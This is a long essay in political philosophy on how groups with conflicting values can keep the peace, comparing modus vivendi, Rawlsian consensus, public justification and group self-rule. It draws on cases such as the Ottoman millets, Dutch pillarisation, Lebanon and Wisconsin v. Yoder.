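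Research in Ukraine suggests that some refusals soften and others do not. In *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2024) found that in July 2022 Ukrainians categorically rejected political and territorial concessions to Russia. When the same researchers studied the question again with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025, resistance to neutrality or to giving up territory had weakened, but people still categorically rejected Russian control (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon 2026, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*). They did not test whether offers of money backfire.

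In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) found more room for a bargain between Israelis and Palestinians than the sacred-value experiments might suggest. In spring 2022, before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the status quo on each of eight issues, giving 256 combinations. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each public valued each change, and found 55 deals that both would prefer to the status quo. The deal with the highest joint gain combined Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people with free movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. It left settlement building and military control as they were.

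The method assumes that people can make such trade-offs, and it averages in the answers of those who refuse. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. But all 55 deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation-state, which does not in itself change any border or transfer any money. Even a study built on trade-offs therefore found that a symbolic concession was indispensable.

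In the same study, fewer than 30 deals were acceptable to both sides among Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict or knew someone who had, compared with 99 among other Israelis. The two groups also differed in age, where they lived and other ways, but adjusting for several of these did not remove the difference in their preferences. In Fearon's model, by contrast, the range of acceptable deals widens as the expected losses from war grow. If violence itself makes people less willing to compromise, a modus vivendi will be harder to reach again after it breaks down.

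### Whether such a peace can last

Rawls's main example of an unstable modus vivendi was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. In the game, such a group's payoff from fighting has risen above 3. Rawls wanted an *overlapping consensus*, a peace that each group supports for its own moral reasons, because it would survive a shift in power. A group that thinks persecution is wrong gains less from it, and if its payoff from suppressing its neighbours is below 3, it has no reason to attack first.

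Rawls was right that self-interest gives a group no reason to keep terms it can profitably break, but he overstated the difference in stability between a bargain and a moral consensus. The Edict of Nantes lasted 87 years, longer than many constitutions. Groups can also write terms that make a shift in power matter less, as the negotiators of the Peace of Westphalia did in 1648. A moral consensus can decay too, since a group's beliefs may change as well as its strength.

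The British political theorist John Horton questions whether the parties to a modus vivendi are as calculating as Rawls supposed. In a passage Rossi quotes, he points out that when we have agreed to something reluctantly and under pressure, we "often still think ourselves bound so to act". He also requires that the terms be in some sense acceptable to everyone, which rules out an arrangement that one side ruthlessly imposes on the other. The sense of being bound makes a modus vivendi more stable than the game suggests, because a devout council member who gave her word about school funding may keep it in a year when she could get away with breaking it. It also makes the arrangement less purely a bargain, since she would be keeping her word for a moral reason.

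Pluralism does not rank either liberty or peace above other values, so Gray also needs a reason to put peace first. Crowder suspects that peaceful coexistence plays the same role in Gray's theory that liberty plays in the theories he attacks. Gray answers that the aim is to reconcile conflicting goods, and that not even peace is supreme among them. Rossi adds that a modus vivendi is possible only where the parties happen to share enough to want one, whereas a utilitarian can in principle maximise happiness in any circumstances. These points make Gray's position consistent, but they do not give a reason to put peace first.

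The American philosopher David McCabe and the German philosopher Fabian Wendt rely more openly on morality. In *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010), McCabe argues that citizens who would each prefer a state built on their own values can accept a liberal one as a compromise, within limits set by a minimal morality that applies to everyone. Wendt argues that peace is itself morally valuable, so people can have moral reasons to accept and keep arrangements they consider less than just. On his view, the devout could think the funding formula unfair and still be wrong to wreck it. Wendt thus supplies the reason that Gray lacks, but he then has to defend the value of peace against people who rank something else higher.

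Rossi points to a drawback for liberals. If the devout became the majority and proposed a religious constitution that kept the peace and protected basic interests, the town's liberals could say they preferred the old terms, but on Gray's view they could not call the new ones less legitimate.

None of these replies would persuade a group that prefers war to coexistence. Its neighbours might still win it over with a symbolic concession, if they can find one that its members care about. Otherwise they have to stay strong enough that the group expects to lose a war.

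## Peace through principles that every group can accept

Rawls thought a peace could outlast a shift in power only if each group believed the terms were just. He therefore had to explain how people who disagree about God and the good life could come to accept the same terms as just.

### From disagreement to an overlapping consensus

Rawls started with the reasons honest and intelligent people keep disagreeing about how to live, which he called the *burdens of judgement*. The evidence is complicated and often conflicts. People who agree on what matters may still weigh it differently. Ideas such as dignity and harm are vague, and how people apply them depends on their experience. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole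 society agreed on one doctrine.

He next limited the people whose agreement he sought to those he called *reasonable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* lists four dispositions of such people. They justify their principles to others and abide by principles others have justified, they accept the burdens of judgement, they refuse to repress other reasonable views, and they argue by methods others can share. Siscoe and Schaefer, in *Incoherent but Reasonable*, stress that this is a practical test, which people can pass without having correct beliefs. The teacher at the town's scripture school could pass even if she thought secular life much worse than her own, as long as she would not use the council to suppress it.

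Rawls then needed principles that did not belong to any one group. He called a religion or a general philosophy of life a *comprehensive doctrine*, because it covers what is valuable in life as a whole. A *political conception of justice* covers only a society's main institutions. It starts from ideas that citizens of a democracy already know, such as fair cooperation between free and equal people. It cannot rest on a religion, or on liberal ideals such as Kant's autonomy and Mill's individuality, because these are also views about how to live. The town's majority therefore may not base a school law on the claim that an unchosen life is a poor one.

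Rawls argued that officials and candidates should draw their reasons from a political conception when they argue about basic rights or justice, which he called *public reason*. He considered this a moral duty, not a legal one, and exempted churches, universities and the press. A devout councillor could appeal to the liberty of parents when defending her school to the council, and tell her congregation that God commands it.

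The last step is the overlapping consensus. Rawls imagined three kinds of citizen who support the same political conception for different reasons. A religious believer holds that faith must be free, a follower of Kant or Mill values autonomy, and someone with no overall philosophy thinks that political values normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. In such a consensus, the people who hold each view would keep supporting the shared principles even if their view became dominant. For example, if religious believers grew to 60 per cent of a town, they would still leave its secular schools open.

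Rawls thought that a consensus of this kind could grow out of a bargain. People first accept religious liberty because the alternative is civil war. Most of them have never worked out exactly how it fits with their other beliefs, so they can come to value it for what it does. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their doctrine and keep the liberty. The Catholic Church followed roughly this path. Its Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom in 1965. John Courtney Murray, who helped draft the declaration, was a Jesuit from the United States, where Catholics had lived with religious freedom for generations. But the declaration came four centuries after the Peace of Augsburg, so communities that need an agreement soon can't count on a change like this.

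Even a complete consensus would leave much of the school dispute open. Rawls wanted basic liberties such as freedom of conscience taken off the political agenda for good, but he expected people to go on arguing about exactly where to separate church and state. He thought the state should make sure that children learn their rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime, and are prepared to support themselves as adults. He did not think it should train them to be autonomous. He admitted that even these lessons might draw some children away from their parents' way of life, and said that society might have to accept this with regret.

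### Why the theory does not need value pluralism

Monists can accept the two burdens of judgement that sound like Berlin's pluralism, namely that there are good considerations on both sides and that no society has room for every value. A hedonist can think that each of two laws would bring pleasures the other would not, and that careful people will disagree about which brings more. Rawls called conceptions of the good incommensurable, but explained that he meant only the "political fact" that citizens have no agreed way of ranking them when they settle questions of justice. He based his case on the history of Europe since the Reformation, and took no position on whether there is a single true moral order.

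Larmore's objection to a state based on pluralism, which Nagel also raises in the London Review of Books, therefore does not apply to the theory. The theory also does not have to settle whether the teacher should become less sure of her faith when clever neighbours reject it. *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* (2025) argues that political liberals have good reasons to take no side on that question.

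### A right to justification

Rawls took his starting points from democratic culture, so it is unclear what he could offer a society without one. Forst starts from a right he thinks every person has. He explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that norms that bind people, above all through the law, need reasons that everyone affected could accept as free and equal persons. These reasons must be *reciprocal*, meaning that nobody may claim what they deny to others or simply assume that others share their values. They must also be *general*, meaning that no affected person's objections are left out.

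Under principles that every group can accept, the devout cannot demand public money for their own school while opposing it for secular ones. Nor can the majority make funding depend on teaching children to question their parents' faith merely because it thinks a questioning life is better. School rules bind children too, so a school that beat its pupils would owe them a justification, even if their parents had agreed to it.

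The right gives each person a qualified veto, since nobody has to accept a rule they can reasonably reject. Besch and Lee, in *Toleration, Reasonableness, and Power*, doubt that this is enough to prevent domination. A devout father might speak at every council meeting and never change a decision, because the others judge his objections unreasonable. Besch and Lee argue that people need real influence over what counts as a justification, and that how much influence each person should have is itself a contested question of value. Forst's principle rules out openly one-sided laws, but it helps less when each side sincerely thinks the other's objection is the unreasonable one.

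### Three possible school laws

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that people could justify a law to one another without sharing any reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach *convergence* and compares it to a trade of apples for bananas. The trade suits both people even if one wants the bananas for a religious ritual that makes no sense to the other.

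Matthew Lister (2011), in a review of *The Order of Public Reason*, explains how Gaus tests a rule. Everyone uses all their own values to rank the possible rules and the option of having no rule. A rule is *eligible* only if everybody prefers it to having none. Gaus imagines slightly idealised people who have reasoned well from their own values, so that nobody can block a rule by bluffing or making a simple mistake.

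Suppose the town has three options for a school law. L1 would fund only common schools that all children attend. L2 would fund any school that teaches a core of reading, mathematics, science and civics. L3 would fund any school, whatever it teaches. With no law, families would have to arrange and pay for schooling themselves. Group A is the secular majority, group B is the devout, and group C consists of poorer families who need public money under any law.

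| Rank | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | L3 | L2 |
| 2 | L2 | L2 | L1 |
| 3 | No law | No law | L3 |
| 4 | L3 | L1 | No law |

B would rather have no law than L1, and A would rather have no law than L3. Only L2 ranks above "no law" in every column, so it is the only law the town can justify to everyone. Neither main group ranks it first. A supports it because the core lessons will widen children's horizons, and B supports it because it pays for the scripture school.

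Now suppose the council adds to the core a biology course that the devout consider blasphemous, and B moves "no law" above L2. B's ranking becomes L3, no law, L2, L1. B now blocks L1 and L2, and A still blocks L3, so none of the three laws can be justified. The main loser is C, which had no quarrel with the other groups and now gets the outcome it ranked last.

Treating "no law" as the default gives the most power to whoever minds the absence of a law least, which in this example means families who can pay for their own schools. Gaus replied, in an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, that basic rules are so valuable that people should be slow to conclude they would be better off without them. His reply is convincing for a law against murder but less so for a school law, because a community that has taught its own children for centuries may prefer to be left alone.

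### Whether there is any common ground

The drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is some evidence that people can agree on principles while disagreeing about their basis. In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from different traditions what human rights rest on. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to their replies, described a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

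The diplomats negotiated the text in a separate process, and they avoided the same question. Brazil proposed that the first article describe human beings as created in the image of God, but withdrew the proposal after other delegates objected. The delegates also removed a phrase saying that people are endowed with reason "by nature", which some took to imply a philosophy of natural law. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

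This was an agreement among governments, made when much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia, one of the states that abstained, had objected to the right to change one's religion, which is close to the main issue in the town's dispute. The delegates also reached agreement partly by keeping the wording broad. Both sides in the town could quote Article 26, which gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education and also says that education should develop the whole personality and promote tolerance between religious groups.

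In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property. The researchers searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies, chosen for their diversity, for passages about these behaviours, and recorded whether people in each society thought them good or bad. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn a man admiration because it showed that he was not afraid of them.

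This is strong evidence against the idea that societies have nothing in common morally. However, the researchers looked only for behaviours that their theory picked out, relied on what outsiders had chosen to write down, and did not find all seven in every society. They also did not measure how people rank the seven when they conflict, although their theory allows societies to rank them differently. Some of the shared values can even make conflict worse. The devout would cite loyalty to family and group, respect for elders and courage to explain why they will never give up their school.

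### People disagree about justice too

People disagree about justice as well as about the good. Those who share a religion often disagree bitterly about taxes, for example, and the burdens of judgement apply to that question too. Rawls's theory seems to assume that people who cannot agree about the good can agree about justice, but he later accepted that they may not. In a 1998 letter, he wrote that his own theory of justice now had only a minor role, as one of a family of reasonable liberal conceptions. Citizens could support different conceptions, provided that each one protected basic liberties, gave them priority and ensured that people had the means to use them.

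Gaus thought this conceded too much for the theory to survive. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* argues that the points of agreement are few and so abstract that citizens have to fall back on their comprehensive doctrines to settle anything definite. His solution was to look for principles everybody could accept rather than the best ones. But Andrew Lister (2011) objects that reasonable people will also disagree about which laws pass this test, partly because they measure coercion differently. Gaus's procedure therefore faces the same kind of disagreement it was meant to avoid.

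The political philosopher Jonathan Quong defends Rawls by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. People who disagree about justice can still share premises, such as the equality of citizens, and argue about what follows, while people who disagree about whether God gave the law may share no relevant premises. A citizen who loses an argument about justice has at least heard reasons of a kind she accepts. This defence works well for a dispute over how much the town should spend on each pupil, but less well for the scripture school, because the majority appeal to the freedom of children and the devout to the freedom of parents. Both are political values, but how much weight each side gives them depends largely on its view of the good life.

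### Who counts as reasonable

A consensus among reasonable people leaves out the people most likely to start a fight. Some people see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth, and Rawls acknowledged that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way". He also came to define a reasonable doctrine as one that accepts constitutional democracy. Siscoe and Schaefer note that this definition could make the project trivial, because the project would then show only that people who accept constitutional democracy can agree to accept it.

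The result still has some value. Rawls wanted to know whether a free society must eventually break apart, given that freedom itself produces incompatible doctrines, and the result shows that a sincere believer can support such a society without giving up her belief. Rawls also let unreasonable people keep their rights, and he expected them to do little damage as long as they remained a small minority. But he gave no reason to expect that they will. If a third of the devout want to close the secular schools and are gaining support, the rest of the town has to rely on a bargain or on its own strength.

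Arneson, replying to Gaus in Cato Unbound, objects that we tolerate religious fundamentalists without believing that their doctrine is rational, so religious toleration never depended on treating all the tolerated views as reasonable. He is right that freedom of worship should not depend on how well believers reason. Rawls can agree, because he used reasonableness to decide whose agreement makes principles legitimate, and whom to tolerate then depends on the content of those principles.

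### Whether a theory of justice can avoid claiming truth

Rawls said that his political conception does not use the concept of truth. Citizens may regard it as true from within their own doctrines, but Rawls himself calls it only reasonable. Raz objected that to recommend a theory of justice is to recommend it as true or valid: "There can be no justice without truth." Siscoe and Schaefer describe a sharper version of the objection, by the American philosopher David Estlund. A cult could also have principles that all its members accept, and nobody thinks this gives it authority over other people. To explain why agreement among reasonable people is different, Rawls has to say that their standard is the right one.

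Siscoe and Schaefer defend Rawls by pointing out that even a very thin notion of truth would exclude some good citizens from the consensus. Some philosophers hold that moral and political claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. These philosophers can cooperate on fair terms as well as anyone, so it would be odd to leave them out because of their theory of language.

This is a good reason for citizens not to bring theories of truth into their political arguments, but it does not answer Estlund. Someone who holds that coercion must be justifiable to all reasonable people is making a moral claim, and presumably thinks it is correct. Rawls came close to admitting this when he wrote that if someone insists that the salvation of a people justifies civil war, we may have no alternative but to deny it. The theory is therefore not neutral, because it includes at least one moral claim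 that some believers reject, though this is far less than a whole philosophy of life.

### Mouffe's case for keeping the conflict open

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Rawls was wrong to look for a consensus that everyone could see as fair. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every political order benefits some groups and excludes others, and that calling the excluded "unreasonable" disguises an exercise of power as a requirement of morality. In her view, politics cannot remove this conflict, but it can tame it by turning *antagonism*, a struggle between enemies who want to destroy each other, into *agonism*, a contest between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their views.

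She also warned that too much agreement between moderate parties is dangerous, because voters who feel they have no real choice turn to parties that offer them an enemy. One of her examples was Austria, where the two largest parties governed together from 1987 to 2000. The far-right Freedom Party's share of the vote rose from about 5 per cent in 1983 to 27 per cent in 1999. The timing fits her argument, but the party also campaigned against immigration, and one country's elections aren't enough to separate the two causes.

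Mouffe is right that people can use "reasonable" to dismiss opponents they would rather not answer. But she also requires political adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality while they fight over what these mean, and she still treats anyone who rejects both as an enemy. Her view therefore excludes people much as Rawls's does, although she is more willing to call this exclusion a political decision.

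Rawls and Mouffe differ most over what should stay open to challenge. In a town with a devout minority, both would expect residents to argue about school hours and science lessons at every election. Rawls would not put the minority's freedom to worship to a vote, whereas Mouffe regards any such settlement as temporary. The minority has good reason to prefer Rawls's arrangement, since under Mouffe's it might have to defend that freedom again every few years.

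## Peace through separate communities with their own rules

A minority that does not want its neighbours voting on its freedom every few years could ask to run its own affairs. Suppose the town sets up two councils, one devout and one secular, each with authority over schools, marriage and inheritance, and every adult chooses which to live under. The groups would have to agree on who decides what, but not on religion or how to raise children. Members who disliked their council's rules could switch to the other. Individuals would depend heavily on this *exit right*, the right to leave a community without being stopped or punished, because no outside authority would check whether each council's rules were fair.

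### Nozick's utopias and Kukathas's islands

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described an imaginary case in which anyone could create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and the inhabitants could do the same. Dissatisfied people would keep leaving until they reached *stable* worlds, which none of their inhabitants would exchange for another stable world. There would be many of these because people want different things. The nearest real equivalent is a range of communities that people can found, join if the members admit them, and leave.

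One of Nozick's arguments resembles Berlin's. If people cannot have every good at once, they will disagree about what to give up, so several communities with different mixtures of goods will suit more of them than one could. But Nozick thought the arrangement would be right even if one kind of society were best for everyone, because nobody could design such a complicated society in advance. People would have to find it by trying out communities and abandoning the bad ones. A monist who doubts that anyone yet knows which society is best can therefore accept the arrangement too.

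These communities may be very illiberal. They can restrict what members read, and a commune can require members to give up their wages or leave. The central state may not impose such rules on everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, this state would keep the peace between communities, protect people's freedom to enter and leave them, and presumably enforce any rights of person, property and contract that members had not given up.

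The Malaysian-born political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks for even less. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as a collection of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that the society is the sea and the associations are islands. The society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, even if life on many islands is not liberal. Most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, but Norton points out that Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient. His main concern is freedom of conscience, so he does not want a state that makes every community just. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes his sympathy with some forms of anarchism, though he does not rule out a state altogether.

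Freedom of association includes the freedom to refuse to associate, which can leave some people shut out of the community they live in. *Thinking About Groups* (2017), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes a hypothetical town where all the white families agree not to hire, serve or sit with the one black family, and to shun any white person who breaks the agreement. Nobody uses force, so a state that only prevents force and protects exit could not stop the shunning. It could only ensure that the family was free to move away, while the people who wronged them stayed in the town.

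### Millets, pillars and the Lebanese pact

The Ottoman sultans let Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews run much of their lives under their own clergy. These communities came to be called *millets*, although historians doubt that the arrangements formed a uniform system before the nineteenth century. The clergy ruled on marriages and divorces, and the communities ran schools and often collected taxes for the state. Non-Muslims paid an extra poll tax and ranked below Muslims, so this was toleration by permission, in Forst's sense.

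A Christian could leave a millet by converting to Islam, but a Muslim who abandoned Islam risked execution until the 1840s. Christians and Jews could also take many disputes to Islamic courts, and some women did so expecting better terms on divorce or inheritance. In 1839 and 1856 the sultan promised his subjects equality whatever their religion, and the millets later adopted constitutions that gave laymen more say. By then many of their members wanted national states. Religious self-government could not satisfy them, because each nation wanted territory and the communities lived side by side. During the First World War the Ottoman government deported and killed Armenians on a vast scale, and in 1923 Greece and Turkey agreed to a compulsory exchange of minorities that uprooted well over a million people.

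The Dutch had a quarrel much like the town's. For decades, Calvinists and Catholics demanded public money for their own schools. In 1917 the parties agreed to fund religious and public schools equally, as part of a bargain that also gave all men the vote. The Dutch increasingly organised their lives in *pillars*: one Catholic, one Protestant, one socialist and a looser liberal one. Each had its own party, newspapers and clubs, and a Catholic could go from a Catholic school to a Catholic trade union and have little to do with anyone else.

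In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968), the Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that the Netherlands was so stable despite its divisions because the leaders of its pillars cooperated, while their followers kept apart and mostly deferred to them. He later developed a general model of power-sharing called *consociational democracy*, in which the leaders of all the main groups govern together. Each group runs its own affairs and can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, and the groups share out seats, jobs and public money in proportion to their size.

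The pillars began to weaken in the 1960s as people stopped deferring to their leaders. The Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 32 per cent in 1963 to 18 per cent in 1972. Nobody fought to keep members in, and leaving was fairly easy because the pillars shared a language, an economy and most of their laws. The school settlement outlasted the pillars, and publicly funded private schools, many of them religious, still teach most Dutch pupils. However, the Netherlands had not been close to civil war, so its history does not show that power-sharing can prevent one.

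Lebanon was a harder test of the idea. Under an unwritten pact of 1943, the president was a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, while the speaker of parliament came to be a Shia Muslim. Christians held six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, a ratio that reflected the census of 1932. The government never held another census, because a new count would have reopened negotiations over how to share power. Muslims came to outnumber Christians, armed Palestinian groups moved their base to the country, and neighbouring states took sides. The civil war of 1975–90 killed perhaps 150,000 people.

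Lijphart counted Lebanon as a success and later blamed outside pressure for much of its failure. But the system itself was flawed because it fixed the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats. Muslims could gain seats only by renegotiating the state, whereas a Dutch pillar's seats changed with its votes at each election. The agreement that ended the war fixed the ratio again, this time giving Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. Religious authorities still control marriage, so couples who want a civil wedding usually fly to Cyprus.

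### The Amish and the high school

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case that Galston cites in defence of expressive liberty, began when Wisconsin fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after the eighth grade. The state superintendent rejected their lawyer's proposed compromise, already in use in Pennsylvania, under which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and otherwise worked at home under their parents.

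Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that enforcing the law would gravely endanger the Amish religion, and that Wisconsin had not shown what one or two more years of school would add. The Amish already taught their children to farm and keep house, and those in the county had no known record of crime, unemployment or public assistance. The Court did not create a general right to separate schooling. Burger thought few other groups could make such a case, and said that someone who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, like Thoreau at Walden Pond, would have no claim under the religion clauses. Justice Byron White added that he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling.

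Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because nobody had asked two of the three children for their views. Frieda Yoder had testified that she stayed away from high school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the majority about her father. He wanted new hearings for the other two families. He wrote that a child might wish to become "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and that missing high school could permanently prevent this. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record suggested that the children disagreed with their parents.

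A hearing would put a 14-year-old in the position of opposing her parents in court, and her answer might only repeat what they had taught her. Still, a right to leave the community at 18 is less useful to someone who stopped school at 14, and Douglas was right that the exemption affects the child's future more than the parents'.

### What leaving costs

Burger wrote that there was "no specific evidence" of Amish people leaving. Douglas cited a study that found 30 per cent had left one Pennsylvania church, and reports of losses of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Far more stay now. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults. Because of this and large families, the Amish population has more than doubled since 2000, to around 400,000.

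A high rate of staying in a community may mean that people are content or that leaving is too hard. Bader makes this point against Nozick's model in *The framework for utopia*. In an imaginary world where anyone can move without difficulty or loss, if nobody leaves, that shows nobody knows of anywhere better. In the real world, it shows this only if people are free from coercion and can switch just as easily. Nozick himself listed the burdens of moving and of finding out about other communities, and he warned that some communities would keep their members ignorant. He also saw that telling people to leave a community where they have friends and have spent much of their lives is harsher than telling them not to join. He proposed that members demand a contract that would compensate them if the rules changed, but someone born into a community never had the chance to negotiate one.

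Amish people who leave after baptism, which comes in late adolescence, face shunning, which can mean that relatives will not eat at the same table with them. Those who leave before baptism usually escape this. Both groups have to look for work without a high-school diploma. Burger expected employers to value their skills and hard work, but farming and carpentry do not prepare anyone for the jobs Douglas had in mind.

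Members of communities that own everything in common can also lose their property. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled members for joining another church. They had worked there all their lives and asked for a share of the colony's assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they were entitled to nothing.

Kukathas maintains that a person can be free to leave a community even when they would lose a great deal by leaving, just as an employee is free to quit a job that pays more than any other they could get. Leaving at a great loss is indeed different from being prevented from leaving. But in *Hofer* the law helped determine how much departing members lost, by deciding who owned the farm. A state that enforces a community's property rules already affects how hard it is to leave, and it could require the community to pay departing members enough to start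 again. If the payments were too large, though, they could bankrupt a community that lives by sharing.

### When those who need to leave cannot

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people who most need a right of exit are often the least able to use it. In many traditional communities, parents give girls less schooling than boys and marry them young, often to husbands they did not choose. A woman who divorces may lose her home or her children. Leaving may also be almost unthinkable to her because she has learned since infancy that obedience is her duty. Men in these communities have more money and education than women, and less reason to leave.

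Okin's second objection was that exit is a poor remedy even for a woman who is able to leave. She may love her religion and her family and object to only one rule. If her community tells her to accept the rule or leave, she can avoid it only by giving up everything else she values there, while the men who benefit from the rule give up nothing.

Some religious women replied that Okin underestimated how much they valued their traditions and how actively they argued about them from within. That is a good reason to listen to them before drafting laws on their behalf, but it does not help women whose communities ignore them. Kukathas mainly worries that a state strong enough to reform every minority is also strong enough to persecute one. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families for decades and said it was for the children's good. Kukathas's warning counts strongly against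 raids and removals, but much less against requiring that girls learn to read or setting a minimum age for marriage.

Galston accepts more of Okin's point. He thinks people have a real right to leave their community only if they know of other ways to live, can assess them, are free from brainwashing and have the skills to survive outside. These conditions would justify a good deal of interference with schools, and they bring him closer to Crowder than his presumption in favour of parents suggests.

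The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposed in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) to divide authority within a single dispute. A religious court might decide whether a couple is divorced, while a state court divides their property. If either court treated a woman badly, she could take that part of the case to the other without leaving her faith. The Ottoman women who went to Islamic courts had a rough version of this choice. Shachar's proposal gives the clergy a reason to treat women better, but it does little for a woman whose family would punish her for switching courts.

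### Whether borders prevent violence

In *Good Fences*, Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2014) tested whether the size and shape of the areas where groups live can predict violence between them. They theorize that scattered groups are too small to impose their customs on public places, and that very large ones govern themselves without much interference. In their account, violence arises at intermediate sizes, when a group is large enough to treat public places as its own but outsiders keep breaking its rules.

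The researchers put census figures for 2,634 Swiss municipalities on a map and gave each place a score. Around each place, they weighted the surrounding population by distance:

weight = (1 − d²/r²) × e^(−d²/r²)

Here *d* is the distance from the place, and *r* is half the width of the patches that are dangerous according to the theory. For patches 24 km wide, the weight is 1 at the centre, 0 at 12 km and about −0.13 at 18 km. At each point, the researchers subtracted the combined population share of all other groups from one group's share, multiplied the difference by the weight, and added up the results. A Catholic area 24 km wide surrounded by Protestants scores high, because both the Catholics inside it and the Protestants around it add to the score. An evenly mixed region scores close to zero, and so does the middle of a large uniform one, where the positive and negative weights cancel.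 To model a border, they replaced the people beyond it with a neutral population.

Without internal borders, the highest score for Catholics and Protestants in Switzerland was 0.57, well above the roughly 0.3 at which the researchers expected violence. Adding the borders of the cantons and of the self-governing districts inside Graubünden reduced it to 0.20. Mountains and lakes lowered the highest score for language groups from 0.48 to 0.33. The worst remaining spot was in the north-west of the canton of Bern, where a long conflict between language groups had involved arson and bombings. The Swiss responded in 1979 by creating a new canton, Jura.

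In the former Yugoslavia, most internal borders cut across ethnic areas. In an earlier version of the study, Rutherford and colleagues (2011) compared their model's predictions with reported violence across the region. The correlation was 0.85 when the model included political borders and 0.72 without them. When it left out borders, the model wrongly predicted violence along the edges of Slovenia and Macedonia, where borders matched the ethnic areas better.

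These results support the idea that a well-placed border can reduce friction, but they do not show that borders alone kept Switzerland peaceful. The Swiss also had prosperity, frequent referendums and long practice at compromise, and the study has no comparable case without these advantages. The researchers also chose the width of the dangerous patches by checking which values fitted reports of violence, though a wide range of widths worked. Borders can also make it easier to organise a war. Seven Catholic cantons formed an alliance in 1845, and two years later they fought a short civil war against most of the rest of Switzerland. In Macedonia, ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the government in 2001, partly near the border with Kosovo, which the researchers had counted as a success.

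### Respect without mixing in India

People can also live apart without a border between them. For *Religion in India* (2021), Pew Research Center interviewed 29,999 adults, including 22,975 Hindus and 3,336 Muslims, face to face in 17 languages. Eighty-four per cent said that respecting all religions was very important to being "truly Indian", and about nine in ten felt very free to practise their own.

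The same respondents also wanted a good deal of distance between religious communities. Eighty-six per cent of Hindus said that all or most of their close friends were Hindu, and 36 per cent would not accept a Muslim as a neighbour. Two-thirds of Hindus and four-fifths of Muslims thought it very important to stop women in their community from marrying outside it. The respondents seem to have understood respect as leaving other religions alone, which is compatible with not wanting to live next to their followers.

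Pew Research Center also found that 74 per cent of Muslims wanted access to their own religious courts for family disputes, while 30 per cent of Hindus thought Muslims should have it. Yet 56 per cent of Muslims opposed "triple talaq", which let a man divorce his wife by saying one word three times, and women opposed it more often than men. People can therefore support their community's courts but oppose some of the rules those courts might apply, which is close to what Okin said about women who want to stay.

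A survey taken at one time cannot show whether separation makes people more respectful or whether more friendships would make them less distant. General respect does not guarantee peace either. In February 2020, a month before the interviews ended, riots in Delhi killed more than 50 people, most of them Muslims.

### What the communities still have to share

Two councils in one town would still share its streets. Nozick asked whether a village's voters may ban conduct they find offensive from its public roads, and admitted he had no clear answer. In Jerusalem in the 1990s, ultra-Orthodox residents wanted Bar-Ilan Street closed to cars on the Sabbath, while secular drivers wanted to use it. Each group had its own schools and neighbourhoods, but they shared this road. The eventual compromise closed it to cars during prayer hours on the Sabbath.

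Taxes raise a similar problem, because a community that supports its own members may object to paying to support outsiders. Congress exempted groups such as the Amish from social security taxes if they gave up the benefits and looked after their own dependants. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer who did not want to pay the tax for his workers. Exemptions are easiest to grant when a group is small and gives up the benefits the tax pays for.

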